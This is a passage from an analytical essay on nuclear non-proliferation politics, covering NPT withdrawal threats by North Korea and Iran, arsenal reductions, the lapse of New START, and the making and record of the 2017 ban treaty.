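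Only some of the nuclear powers' most committed critics withhold cooperation. Four of the six members of the New Agenda Coalition (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have accepted the Additional Protocol, while Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further NPT commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. But Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and its nuclear submarine project from closer inspection, and Egypt's main complaint is Israel's arsenal, so both might refuse the protocol even if the United States and Russia resumed cuts.

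Refusing new obligations is the most credible threat available to most non-nuclear states, since it does them little harm and many have already done it. But the refusals have gained them little, because for more than twenty years the nuclear-weapon states have chosen to go without a compulsory protocol rather than offer disarmament measures in return for one.

### Whether membership restrains anyone

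A threat to leave the NPT is serious only if membership makes a difference. If a country has no interest in the bomb, its departure would change little. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reviews 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and governments hide when their programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

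The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is hard to measure, mainly because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons will sign readily, so members might have avoided pursuing them even without the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then comparing similar countries inside and outside it, year by year. They found that a non-member had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. Their model cannot account for intentions that governments conceal, but an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse the finding.

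If Fuhrmann and Lupu are roughly right, the nuclear powers have good reason to keep countries in the treaty, but their study does not test whether disarmament by the nuclear powers would do so. The treaty's restraint on its members also weakens their threat to leave, because a new government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join cannot expel the inspectors without revealing its plans to countries that might impose sanctions or attack. Kaplow (2015) used a statistical method designed for legislators' votes to estimate governments' attitudes to non-proliferation from the agreements they had joined. If a state then sought nuclear weapons, this pattern of membership significantly affected the likelihood of costly measures against it.

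### An illustration of the bargaining

The nuclear powers value non-proliferation. Research discussed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68*, a debate among historians and political scientists, treats it as a central aim of American strategy in the Cold War. But a nuclear power deciding whether to make a concession has to consider both how much it values other states' cooperation and how much the concession would change their behaviour.

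Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the NPT and that its exit would do a nuclear power 100 units of harm. A concession that lowers the chance to 5 per cent is worth 5 units to the nuclear power (5 per cent of 100). The nuclear power will make a vague promise that does it 1 unit of harm but refuse a real cut that does it 20. The cut would be worth making only if it lowered the chance of exit by more than 20 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 10 per cent.

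| Who might leave | Concession | Cost of exit to the nuclear power | Chance of exit, before and after | Value of concession | Cost of concession | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary state | Vague promise | 100 | 10% to 5% | 5 | 1 | Accept |
| One ordinary state | Real cut | 100 | 10% to 5% | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Ten ordinary states | Real cut | 100 each | 10% to 5% each | 50 | 20 | Accept |
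| One state that could gain by arming | Real cut | 300 | 60% to 55% | 15 | 20 | Refuse |
| One state that could gain by arming | Security guarantee | 300 | 60% to 20% | 120 | 30 | Accept |

Ten states can make it worthwhile for a nuclear power to cut its arsenal if the cut affects whether each of them stays in the treaty. But it is hard to convince the nuclear power that they would leave. Each state would still be better off in the treaty if the threat failed, and each might hope that the others would leave first. A vague promise might also satisfy enough of them to make the cut unnecessary.

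A state that could gain by arming is more likely to stop cooperating, and its exit would harm the nuclear power more because it could produce a new arsenal. But if the state wants a bomb because of a hostile neighbour, cuts to the American arsenal would hardly affect its decision, while an American security guarantee might. Such a state could obtain a great deal by threatening to leave, though probably not disarmament. Cuts would influence it more if its enemy were the nuclear power itself, but that power would then have to reduce its arsenal while an adversary was threatening to build one.

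The nuclear powers' response to India's 1974 nuclear test followed this pattern. According to Robichaud, the United States renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Supplier countries agreed on a list of items they would export only under inspection. Scheinman notes that Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop suspected weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. None of these measures required a nuclear power to give up a warhead, and together they worked well enough that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since.

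### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea has twice announced that it was leaving the NPT. In March 1993, after IAEA inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave the required three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before the notice ran out, while it negotiated with the United States. Under an October 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The United States also agreed to give formal assurances that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

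The agreement broke down in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions.

North Korea thus won valuable concessions by threatening to leave, but the United States did not commit to reducing its arsenal. A possible exception came before the first announcement. North Korea had refused to accept inspections until the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The United States withdrew them in late 1991, and North Korea signed an inspection agreement in January 1992. But the withdrawal was part of a worldwide removal of short-range weapons, which President George H. W. Bush ordered mainly to encourage the collapsing Soviet Union to do the same. North Korea's demand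 probably played at most a small part in his decision.

North Korea's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty had force because the country had a plutonium plant. A country with no means of making a bomb could have sent the same letter of withdrawal and received much less in return. North Korea's departure also did less damage to the treaty than many people feared, because no other member has since withdrawn. A nuclear power would probably conclude from this that one withdrawal is unlikely to lead to many others.

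### Iran and other threats in late 2026

Iran is the member closest to leaving. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. It has stopped giving the agency updated reports on its nuclear material. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Later that month Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran is therefore using inspectors' access to bargain for a settlement with Washington rather than for cuts in nuclear arsenals.

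Iranian politicians disagree about whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian news report, describes an urgent proposal to withdraw by the MP Hosseinali Haji-Deligani. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had directed that Iran stay. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could do it further harm.

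The debate continued in November, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) linked it to the American aim of stopping any Iranian nuclear programme. In *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, the MP Qashqavi questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the attacks. On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

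Ardestani's objection applies to any country in Iran's position. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Other governments are therefore likely to treat notice of withdrawal as a sign of a bomb programme, and Iran's enemies would have three months to act before the withdrawal took effect. A Russian or Chinese veto could block new Security Council sanctions but not an air strike. Iran could leave more safely once it had a bomb, but its main bargaining power would then come from the bomb rather than from its treaty membership.

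Other governments have spoken of arming without threatening to leave the treaty. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, suggested in January 2023 that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. The United States responded that April by offering closer consultation on nuclear planning and making its own nuclear weapons more visible in the region, with a promised visit by a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT at the same time.

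### What caused the cuts of the past

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than 80 per cent since the 1980s. The 1986 peak is an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, and the later figures are January estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. All include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Year | Estimated warheads worldwide | Average yearly fall since the previous figure |
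|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 70,300 | |
| 2010 | 22,600 | About 2,000 |
| 2015 | 15,850 | 1,350 |
| 2020 | 13,400 | 490 |
| 2026 | 12,187 | About 200 |

Nearly all of the reduction came from the American and Soviet arsenals, which Robichaud puts at a combined 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. The two governments had agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut their long-range forces. Later that year Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, each announced large withdrawals of short-range weapons without signing anything, which was the kind of reduction by mutual example that Roshchin had in mind in 1967.

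The timing supports Ford's view that these cuts came from the end of the Cold War. According to US government figures, the American stockpile halved from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, before the NPT's members met to decide on its extension. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, Soviet troops were leaving central Europe, and thousands of short-range weapons no longer had a military purpose. Non-nuclear states had been demanding cuts since the 1960s, but the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew for most of that time.

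Non-nuclear states may have had some influence, as the concessions before the 1995 conference suggest, but the effect is too small to see in the totals. The cuts also did not clearly improve other countries' behaviour, although the linkage argument predicts that they would. Scheinman notes that North Korea and Iran accelerated secret programmes while the United States and Russia were reducing their long-range arsenals. But the Additional Protocol and stricter export controls also date from this period, so he considers the record inconclusive.

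Four countries have given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as the apartheid government neared its end and Soviet influence in the region declined. In return for economic help and security promises, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The pressure and most of the money in those three cases came from nuclear powers, above all the United States, which did not want three new nuclear-armed states. Non-nuclear states could not offer Washington or Moscow comparable rewards or make comparable threats.

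### The end of New START and the new build-ups

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. As the treaty neared its end, President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe its central limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Donald Trump did not accept the offer and said he would seek a broader arrangement that included China. The decision to let New START lapse in February 2026 depended on relations among Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and there is no sign that either party to the treaty expected to lose the cooperation of non-nuclear states as a result.

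The worldwide total of nuclear warheads is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired years ago, but the number available for military use is rising. China's arsenal has grown fastest, from an estimated 410 warheads in January 2023 to 600 in January 2025. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260.

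The growth of China's nuclear arsenal is a problem for the linkage argument because China is a party to the NPT. Non-nuclear states could reduce their nuclear cooperation with Beijing, but many want Chinese trade and investment more than they want to punish it for a few hundred warheads. No member has left the NPT over China's build-up or the end of New START, so neither Beijing nor Washington has much reason to expect that further expansion would lead other states to abandon the treaty.

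## Delegitimization and the making of the 2017 ban

Supporters of the ban treaty wanted to influence the nuclear powers without threatening to leave the NPT. They chose delegitimization and pursued it between 2013 and 2017 through three conferences, a UN working group and a treaty negotiation. The nuclear powers stayed away from most of these meetings, and the United States urged its allies not to join the treaty.

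### What delegitimization means

Delegitimization turns law and public opinion against a weapon. Coercion threatens a government with something it fears, such as sanctions, while persuasion tries to convince the government that it would be safer without the weapon. The ban treaty binds only the states that accept it, and no nuclear power has done so. Even if a nuclear-armed government believes in its weapons, fears no punishment and has no duty under the treaty, supporters of the ban expect its position to weaken as voters, allies and its own officials become less willing to defend the weapons.

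*Pathways to nuclear disarmament*, Ritchie's 2016 paper for the UN working group, contrasts delegitimizing nuclear weapons with devaluing them, which happens when a nuclear power decides that it needs them less. Ritchie calls the American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991 "surface devaluing" because both governments still believed in deterrence. The nuclear powers control how far devaluing goes, but legitimacy depends on what other states think, so non-nuclear states can withhold it without anyone's permission.

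Ritchie names four things that make a practice legitimate: legal validity, rules that people can justify, consent, and equal treatment. The five nuclear-weapon states can use the NPT to claim all but equal treatment. A ban without exceptions would challenge the weapons' legitimacy on all four grounds. It would dispute the legal case for them, replace rules about state security with rules about harm to people, record that its members no longer consent, and treat every country alike. Ritchie accepts that stigma would not follow automatically. Governments also answer mainly to their own citizens, and American or Russian voters may consider their country's arsenal legitimate even if Austria or Mexico does not.

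### The chain from a ban to disarmament

Campaigners expected a ban to lead gradually to disarmament. PeaceWomen's campaign booklet *Banning nuclear weapons* says a treaty would make the weapons illegal and stigmatize possession, which would make disarmament easier. The full argument has six steps, and each rests on an assumption.

| Link | How it should work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reframe | Survivors, doctors and scientists move the debate from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people | Evidence of harm can outweigh arguments about security |
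| Prohibit | Most states adopt a ban without exceptions | A ban carries authority even if no nuclear power accepts it |
| Stigmatize | Governments condemn possession, and banks stop financing the companies that make the weapons | People apply the ban to countries that never agreed to it |
| Change opinion in allied democracies | Voters and members of parliament press their governments to join | They care enough to accept a risk to their alliance |
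| Shift policy | Allies stop hosting the weapons or helping to plan their use | The nuclear powers need this help and cannot replace it |
| Disarm | Nuclear powers join the treaty or negotiate the elimination of their arsenals | Rivals disarm too, including those without free elections |

The treaty does not mention financing, but its supporters read the ban on giving anyone assistance with nuclear weapons as covering investment in the companies that make them.

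Allied democracies matter because their voters could push a Dutch or German government to use the leverage it has from hosting American nuclear bombs.

The whole chain is much less likely to work than any one link. To use an invented figure, if each of the six links had a 70 per cent chance of working once the previous one had worked, disarmament would follow about 12 per cent of the time. Supporters can fairly answer that partial success, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from one allied country, would still be worthwhile.

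The campaign for the 2017 ban followed the model of earlier campaigns to ban landmines and cluster munitions, in which sympathetic governments and civil-society groups worked together. Considine points out that those campaigns stigmatized weapons previously seen as relatively unproblematic. There was already a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, but the new campaign had to extend it to possessing them, which the nuclear powers regard as a source of security.

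In *On Theories of Change* (2026), Heather Williams is more sceptical of the argument. She directs a nuclear research project at CSIS, attended all three conferences and wrote the study for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. She doubts that law drives disarmament, that states without nuclear weapons can give nuclear powers enough reason to change, and that other nuclear powers would follow if one disarmed. Public pressure works best in democracies, so a successful campaign might disarm Britain and France while Russia, China and North Korea kept their weapons.

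Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led the Vienna conference, replies to the last point in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021). He says the treaty opposes the weapons themselves and does not single out any country. He adds that democracies also argue more openly about human rights and climate change, and that people expect progress on those issues to start in democracies. This is a good defence of holding the debate, but it does not explain how public pressure would reach Moscow or Beijing.

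### The conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

The campaign began when the 2010 NPT Review Conference adopted a document expressing "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use" of nuclear weapons. That April Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had urged diplomats to treat nuclear weapons as a humanitarian issue and not only a matter of military doctrine. The Red Cross and Switzerland had lobbied for the conference to express this concern, and France and other nuclear-weapon states objected before agreeing to the wording. In May 2012 Switzerland read out a statement on these consequences on behalf of 16 countries. By 2015, 159 countries supported a similar statement.

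Norway hosted the first conference, in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013, and described it as a discussion of facts. The conference summary concluded that no country or international body could cope with the immediate humanitarian emergency after a nuclear explosion, and that the effects would cross borders. India and Pakistan attended, but the five nuclear-weapon states stayed away, saying in a joint statement that the meeting might distract from practical steps towards disarmament.

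Norway also brought in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of civil-society groups founded in Melbourne in 2007, as the conference's non-governmental partner. ICAN had earlier worked for a nuclear weapons convention, a detailed agreement to dismantle arsenals under inspection, which would need the nuclear powers to take part. It now wanted a simple ban that other states could adopt without them. Norway's government was ICAN's main funder until a centre-right coalition took office in late 2013 and the funding ended.

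Delegates from 148 states came to the second conference, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014. Toshiki Fujimori, a survivor of Hiroshima, repeated his father's description of the city the day after the bombing, with the bodies of schoolgirls along the river. Several American allies spoke against a ban. Germany argued that the comparison with landmines was unconvincing because landmines had never played a central role in the international system. The Mexican chairman, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, nevertheless closed the meeting by calling for a legally binding instrument. According to Williams, this surprised even Kmentt, whose government had offered to host the next conference.

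Campaigners also thought that the diplomatic process would be useful in itself. *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, predicted that negotiations would provide "unprecedented opportunities for political pressure". Even a government that had ignored a seminar on radiation would have to decide how to vote on a treaty and defend its vote at home.

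The third conference, in Vienna on 8 and 9 December 2014, drew 158 states. For the first time these included two nuclear-weapon states, the United States and Britain, while China sent a non-governmental representative. Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal Australian, described the "black mist" that had spread from a nuclear test and sickened people. The American delegation gave its national statement immediately after test victims spoke, instead of waiting for the session reserved for governments. Ambassador Adam Scheinman blamed a miscommunication, but many participants thought the United States was not taking the subject seriously.

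Austria ended the conference with a pledge of its own, to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. According to Ritchie, 127 other governments had endorsed it by May 2016. The endorsements were not legally binding, but they showed the organisers that they probably had the votes for a treaty.

### From the working group to the General Assembly

After the 2015 Review Conference failed, supporters of a ban took the idea to the General Assembly, where they did not need any nuclear power's agreement. In the Conference on Disarmament, the usual forum for such a treaty, any nuclear-armed member could have stopped the talks.

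The Assembly set up an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, to discuss legal measures for reaching and keeping a world without nuclear weapons. The group met in Geneva for 15 days between February and August 2016 under a Thai chairman, Thani Thongphakdi (UNIDIR, *The 2016 Open-ended Working Group*, 2016). An earlier group, in 2013, had called for attention to the security concerns of nuclear-armed states, but Williams found no such attention in 2016.

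Members also had to decide what to negotiate first. Brazil suggested prohibiting the weapons at once and working out their elimination and verification later. Many American allies wanted to involve the nuclear powers and proceed in smaller steps. Australia led the opposition to the group's report, arguing that the draft made it look as if everyone agreed. Tabirian (2016), in *State Dept.: U.N. Working Group’s Push for Nuke Ban ‘Unbalanced, Unrealistic’*, reported that the group adopted the report by vote and recommended opening negotiations in 2017.

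Austria and five other countries circulated a draft mandate for the talks that September, despite what Associated Press' *Non-nuclear states advance push for UN treaty to ban nukes* (2016) called "arm-twisting" by nuclear powers. A General Assembly committee approved it in October. The full Assembly authorised the talks on 23 December, with smaller vote totals than the committee's (Ifft, *Understanding the Ban Treaty*, 2017).

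| Date | Who voted | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | General Assembly | Set up the working group | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| August 2016 | Working group | Recommend negotiations in 2017 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | General Assembly committee | Begin negotiations | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly | Authorise negotiations | 113 | 35 | 13 |
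| July 2017 | Negotiating conference | Adopt the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Opposition fell from 38 votes in October 2016 to one in July 2017 because almost all the opponents stayed away from the talks. The final vote therefore measures how many governments supported a ban but not how many opposed it.

### The 2017 talks and what they left for later

The negotiations opened in New York on 27 March 2017 under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, and delegates adopted the treaty on 7 July after about four weeks of meetings. By comparison, Williams notes that the United States and Russia took 11 months to negotiate New START. About 100 civil-society organisations took part, many of them members of ICAN. They could make statements and talk to delegates on the floor during the drafting.

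The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations. Its parliament had insisted that the government take part after campaigners collected 40,000 signatures. Singapore abstained in the final vote, and the Dutch government cast the only vote against the treaty, which it considered incompatible with its NATO obligations. The campaign had helped bring the government to the negotiations but had not changed its policy on nuclear weapons.

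Non-nuclear states had spent decades asking for disarmament. Kmentt explains that they pursued a ban without the nuclear powers because it was the one potentially transformative step they could take by themselves. Waiting would have given the nuclear powers a veto over the text, and probably over whether there would be a treaty at all.

The choice left the negotiators without the people who knew most about dismantling warheads. An inspector has to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one, since passing on that knowledge could break the NPT. The delegates adopted what diplomats called a "South Africa-plus" approach, in which a nuclear power that disarms would declare what it had and cooperate with IAEA inspectors. They did not try to design a system for inspecting warheads without revealing how they are built. South Africa's arsenal had been tiny, while Russia and the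 United States have thousands of warheads. If a country joins before destroying its warheads, the treaty leaves oversight of their destruction to a "competent international authority" that its members must designate later.

Critics also objected that the treaty does not require members to accept the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. Kmentt replies that each member must at least keep its existing inspection arrangements, so a country with the protocol cannot drop it. A country without it only has to meet the NPT's standard. According to Williams, who draws on Kmentt's account, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela were among the states that resisted a stricter rule because they had not accepted the protocol.

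Whether these gaps matter depends on the treaty's purpose. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, said campaigners had wanted a treaty to make pariahs of those who keep nuclear weapons, more than one for surveillance and punishment. A ban can stigmatize weapons without rules for counting them. Yet a government considering disarmament would need to know how it could verify its rivals' compliance, and the negotiators left that question until a nuclear power wanted to join. Postponing it was reasonable in 2017, since any detailed scheme would have been guesswork without the nuclear powers, but it also made the treaty easier for them to dismiss.

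### How the nuclear powers responded

American officials put most of their effort into keeping allies out. On 17 October 2016, ten days before the committee vote, the United States sent a paper to other NATO members. It asked them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations that followed, as quoted in ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban*. All NATO members voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained.

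The paper dealt with how a ban would affect military cooperation in practice. *Under pressure* (Peace and Health Blog, 2016) reports that the United States reviewed the treaty provisions suggested by the working group and concluded that at least nine could directly affect its ability to protect allies in Europe and Asia. A treaty member could not assist or encourage the United States in planning or training for nuclear use, so an ally that joined would have to stop its air force from practising for nuclear missions, even if it had no bombs on its soil.

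Washington argued that a ban could disrupt NATO and also that a ban without nuclear-armed states would be meaningless. These claims are compatible, since a treaty could disrupt NATO without removing any Russian warheads, though campaigners saw a contradiction. The paper does support the campaigners' assumption that the United States needs its allies' help. It is weaker evidence for the later steps in their argument, because an American government that feared losing a base would not necessarily give up its arsenal if it lost one.

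Thomas Countryman, a former senior official, told Williams in an interview that the State Department measured success by whether allies stayed out of the talks and the treaty. By that standard, American diplomacy worked. Only one ally, the Netherlands, came to the talks, and none has joined the treaty. American pressure may not have been the main reason. Several allied governments had been arguing against a ban since Nayarit, and all of them relied on American protection.

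Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, argued on the day the talks opened that "bad actors" such as North Korea would ignore a ban while law-abiding countries disarmed. When the treaty opened for signature in September 2017, NATO's governing council said the treaty disregarded the state of international security.

In October 2020, when the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it. The letter said they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). It also claimed that the five nuclear-weapon states and NATO were united against the treaty's possible effects. Fihn said the letter showed nervousness and perhaps panic. No government withdrew, and the fiftieth ratification came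 before the end of the month. Washington had much less influence over these governments than over its allies because most did not depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

### Boycott or exclusion

Kmentt writes that the nuclear-weapon states "boycotted" the conferences, the working group and the treaty talks. He says they refused to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to bystander countries because they had no good answer, and attacked the idea of a ban instead. They could not fairly blame the process for being divisive after choosing to stay away.

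Williams calls the boycott a myth. She interviewed officials from the Obama and first Trump administrations, who told her there was no coordinated boycott and few people in Washington cared enough to organise one. Before the Nayarit conference, the State Department offered to send an expert on responding to a nuclear accident or attack. Mexico published the agenda without taking up the offer, and Williams considers this the deciding reason the Americans stayed away. Before the Vienna conference, Austrian officials assured the Americans that it would stick to facts, but it ended with a pledge to pursue a ban. She concludes that the organisers deliberately kept the nuclear powers at a distance because those powers might have slowed the campaign for a ban.

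Her interviews are useful because Kmentt and other supporters of the treaty wrote most of its history. But the officials she interviewed were recalling events seven to eleven years later, and it suited them to deny that they had refused to talk about disarmament. Kmentt was equally involved on the other side.

Other evidence suggests more coordination than the officials remembered. The five governments issued a joint statement about Oslo. Emails released under Britain's freedom of information law suggested that Britain had planned to attend but changed its mind to preserve unity among the five. Williams's own sources recall that Russia and others were "outraged" at the idea of the United States sending a delegation to Nayarit. Papers released by the UK Ministry of Defence show that Britain, France and the United States explained their votes on the 2016 resolution in a joint note. The five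 knew one another's positions and tried to keep them aligned, though none of this proves that one government directed the others.

Whether the nuclear powers boycotted the process or were excluded from it also depends on the meeting. "Boycott" is wrong for Vienna, because the United States and Britain attended. It fits the 2017 talks much better, since they were open to every UN member and the United States asked its allies not to join. *World Powers Sit Out U.N. Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Negotiations* (2017), in the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, used the word at the time. "Exclusion" describes the rules of those talks better than the attendance. The organisers let the nuclear powers in but chose a procedure in which they could not block anything, and those governments were unlikely to accept that for a treaty about their own arsenals.

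Williams argues that conferences limited to facts could have kept nuclear powers and their critics talking to each other, which might have improved public understanding of the risks. Supporters of the ban would answer that governments had already discussed disarmament together for decades under the NPT.

### The rival step-by-step theory

The nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies say they also want to eliminate nuclear weapons, but step by step. In Williams's account, relations between rival powers have to improve first. Each government can then decide that it needs fewer weapons, share information about its forces, negotiate cuts that both sides can verify, and carry them out. The approach also includes bringing the test-ban treaty into force and ending the production of fissile material. Many umbrella states prefer to call these measures "building blocks", which governments can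 work on at the same time.

The theory fits the history of the large reductions, which came when the Cold War ended. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, has said that in the 1990s the Defense Department reassessed the threats it faced and then found it could cut the arsenal.

The approach offers less guidance on how to reach zero nuclear weapons. It assumes that all the nuclear powers want to disarm completely and that security conditions will one day allow it. Williams thinks the approach has the better record but still finds several gaps. A country may keep a few weapons for a particular military task, such as destroying deep bunkers, even when it has little need to deter anyone. The last warheads will be the hardest to give up. The theory also treats security as outside governments' control, although a nuclear power that invades its neighbour makes everyone less secure.

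Kmentt objects that there will always be some real or imagined imbalance between states, so a government that waits for better conditions can wait forever. Neither the theory nor Article VI sets a standard for judging whether a nuclear power has waited too long.

The Trump administration tried to give the theory more content. In 2019 Christopher Ford, by then at the State Department, started a forum called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, in which 42 countries discussed the obstacles to disarmament. It held two full meetings that year, but its informal discussions worked poorly after the pandemic forced them online.

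Former Obama officials told Williams that the ban campaign drew attention away from real opportunities. The administration was negotiating with Iran, and in 2013 Obama had offered to cut deployed long-range weapons by up to a third if Russia did the same. Williams thinks some of the ban's supporters could have helped press Moscow to negotiate. This seems doubtful, because Russia did not take up the offer, which came almost four years before the treaty talks began, and non-nuclear states never had much influence over Russian arms control policy.

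Ritchie argues that governments can pursue both a ban on nuclear weapons and step-by-step disarmament, because a ban does not prevent the United States and Russia from cutting their arsenals or ratifying a test ban. The nuclear powers find the combination harder to accept, since the step-by-step approach lets them rely on deterrence until the last step, while the ban treaty's supporters want to make that reliance shameful now.

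## What the ban treaty has changed and what it has not

The ban treaty has given its members new duties and a new forum. No umbrella state has joined it, and there is no sign that any nuclear power has changed its arsenal or doctrine because of it.

Supporters did not expect quick disarmament, so it is fairer to judge the treaty by what they predicted. Williams takes three measures of success from a forecast by Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN: whether members implement the treaty, whether outsiders adhere to the new norm, and whether more states join. The forecast, published in 2021, the year the treaty entered into force, also gave rough dates.

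| What ICAN's staff forecast in 2021 | When | Record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members begin helping victims and cleaning up test sites | First few years | An action plan and an agreed aid mechanism, but no trust fund |
| Banks, cities and other bodies in outside states follow the norm | First few years | Some pension funds and hundreds of cities have done so |
| Outside states, including nuclear powers, engage with the treaty and adjust their weapons policies | Within a decade | A few NATO members observed meetings, with no clear change in policy |
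| Outside states join | Over time | 75 parties, none of them a nuclear power or an umbrella state |

### What members have done

Besides its prohibitions, the treaty's main duties concern people harmed by nuclear weapons. Article 6 requires each member to help victims of nuclear use or testing who are under its jurisdiction, and to take steps towards cleaning up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other members to assist if they can. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it affected, but every government known to have tested them is outside the treaty. The cost therefore falls on affected members such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested, and on any other members that choose to contribute.

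Many victims also live in countries that have not joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) features Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father lost his sight because of British tests in South Australia in 1953. Australia is not a party, so it has no obligations to her community under Article 6.

Members held their first meeting in Vienna in June 2022 and adopted a 50-point action plan. Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* describes debates there about how to attract more countries and how much time a nuclear power should get to eliminate its arsenal after joining. Members decided to give nuclear powers up to ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension, and host countries 90 days to remove another state's weapons. Williams is therefore mistaken that the only timeline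 so far is "immediately". The treaty text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* uses that word for taking weapons off operational status and leaves the deadline for removing hosted weapons to the first meeting.

Members have complied unevenly with the treaty. Williams found that only about half had submitted reports and that members were still working out common reporting guidelines in late 2025. She also questions whether some members are breaking the ban on assisting with nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan hosts a Russian missile range at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tested a nuclear-capable missile in 2023. The Kazakh government responded that the test involved no nuclear weapon or explosive device. That may be enough as a legal defence, but the other members have largely avoided the subject, which makes it harder for them to criticise NATO countries for helping the United States.

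Palau raises a similar problem. It belongs to the ban treaty and also has a Compact of Free Association with the United States, which makes Washington responsible for its defence. Williams names the Philippines as another compact state, but the only others are the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. The Philippines instead has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Ban Monitor does not count it as an umbrella state, so its membership of the ban treaty does not show that a country can join while keeping nuclear protection.

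Critics also feared that the ban would draw countries out of the NPT. A few of the ban's supporters do want states to leave, arguing that the nuclear-weapon states have broken Article VI, but no member of the ban treaty has left.

### The first review conference

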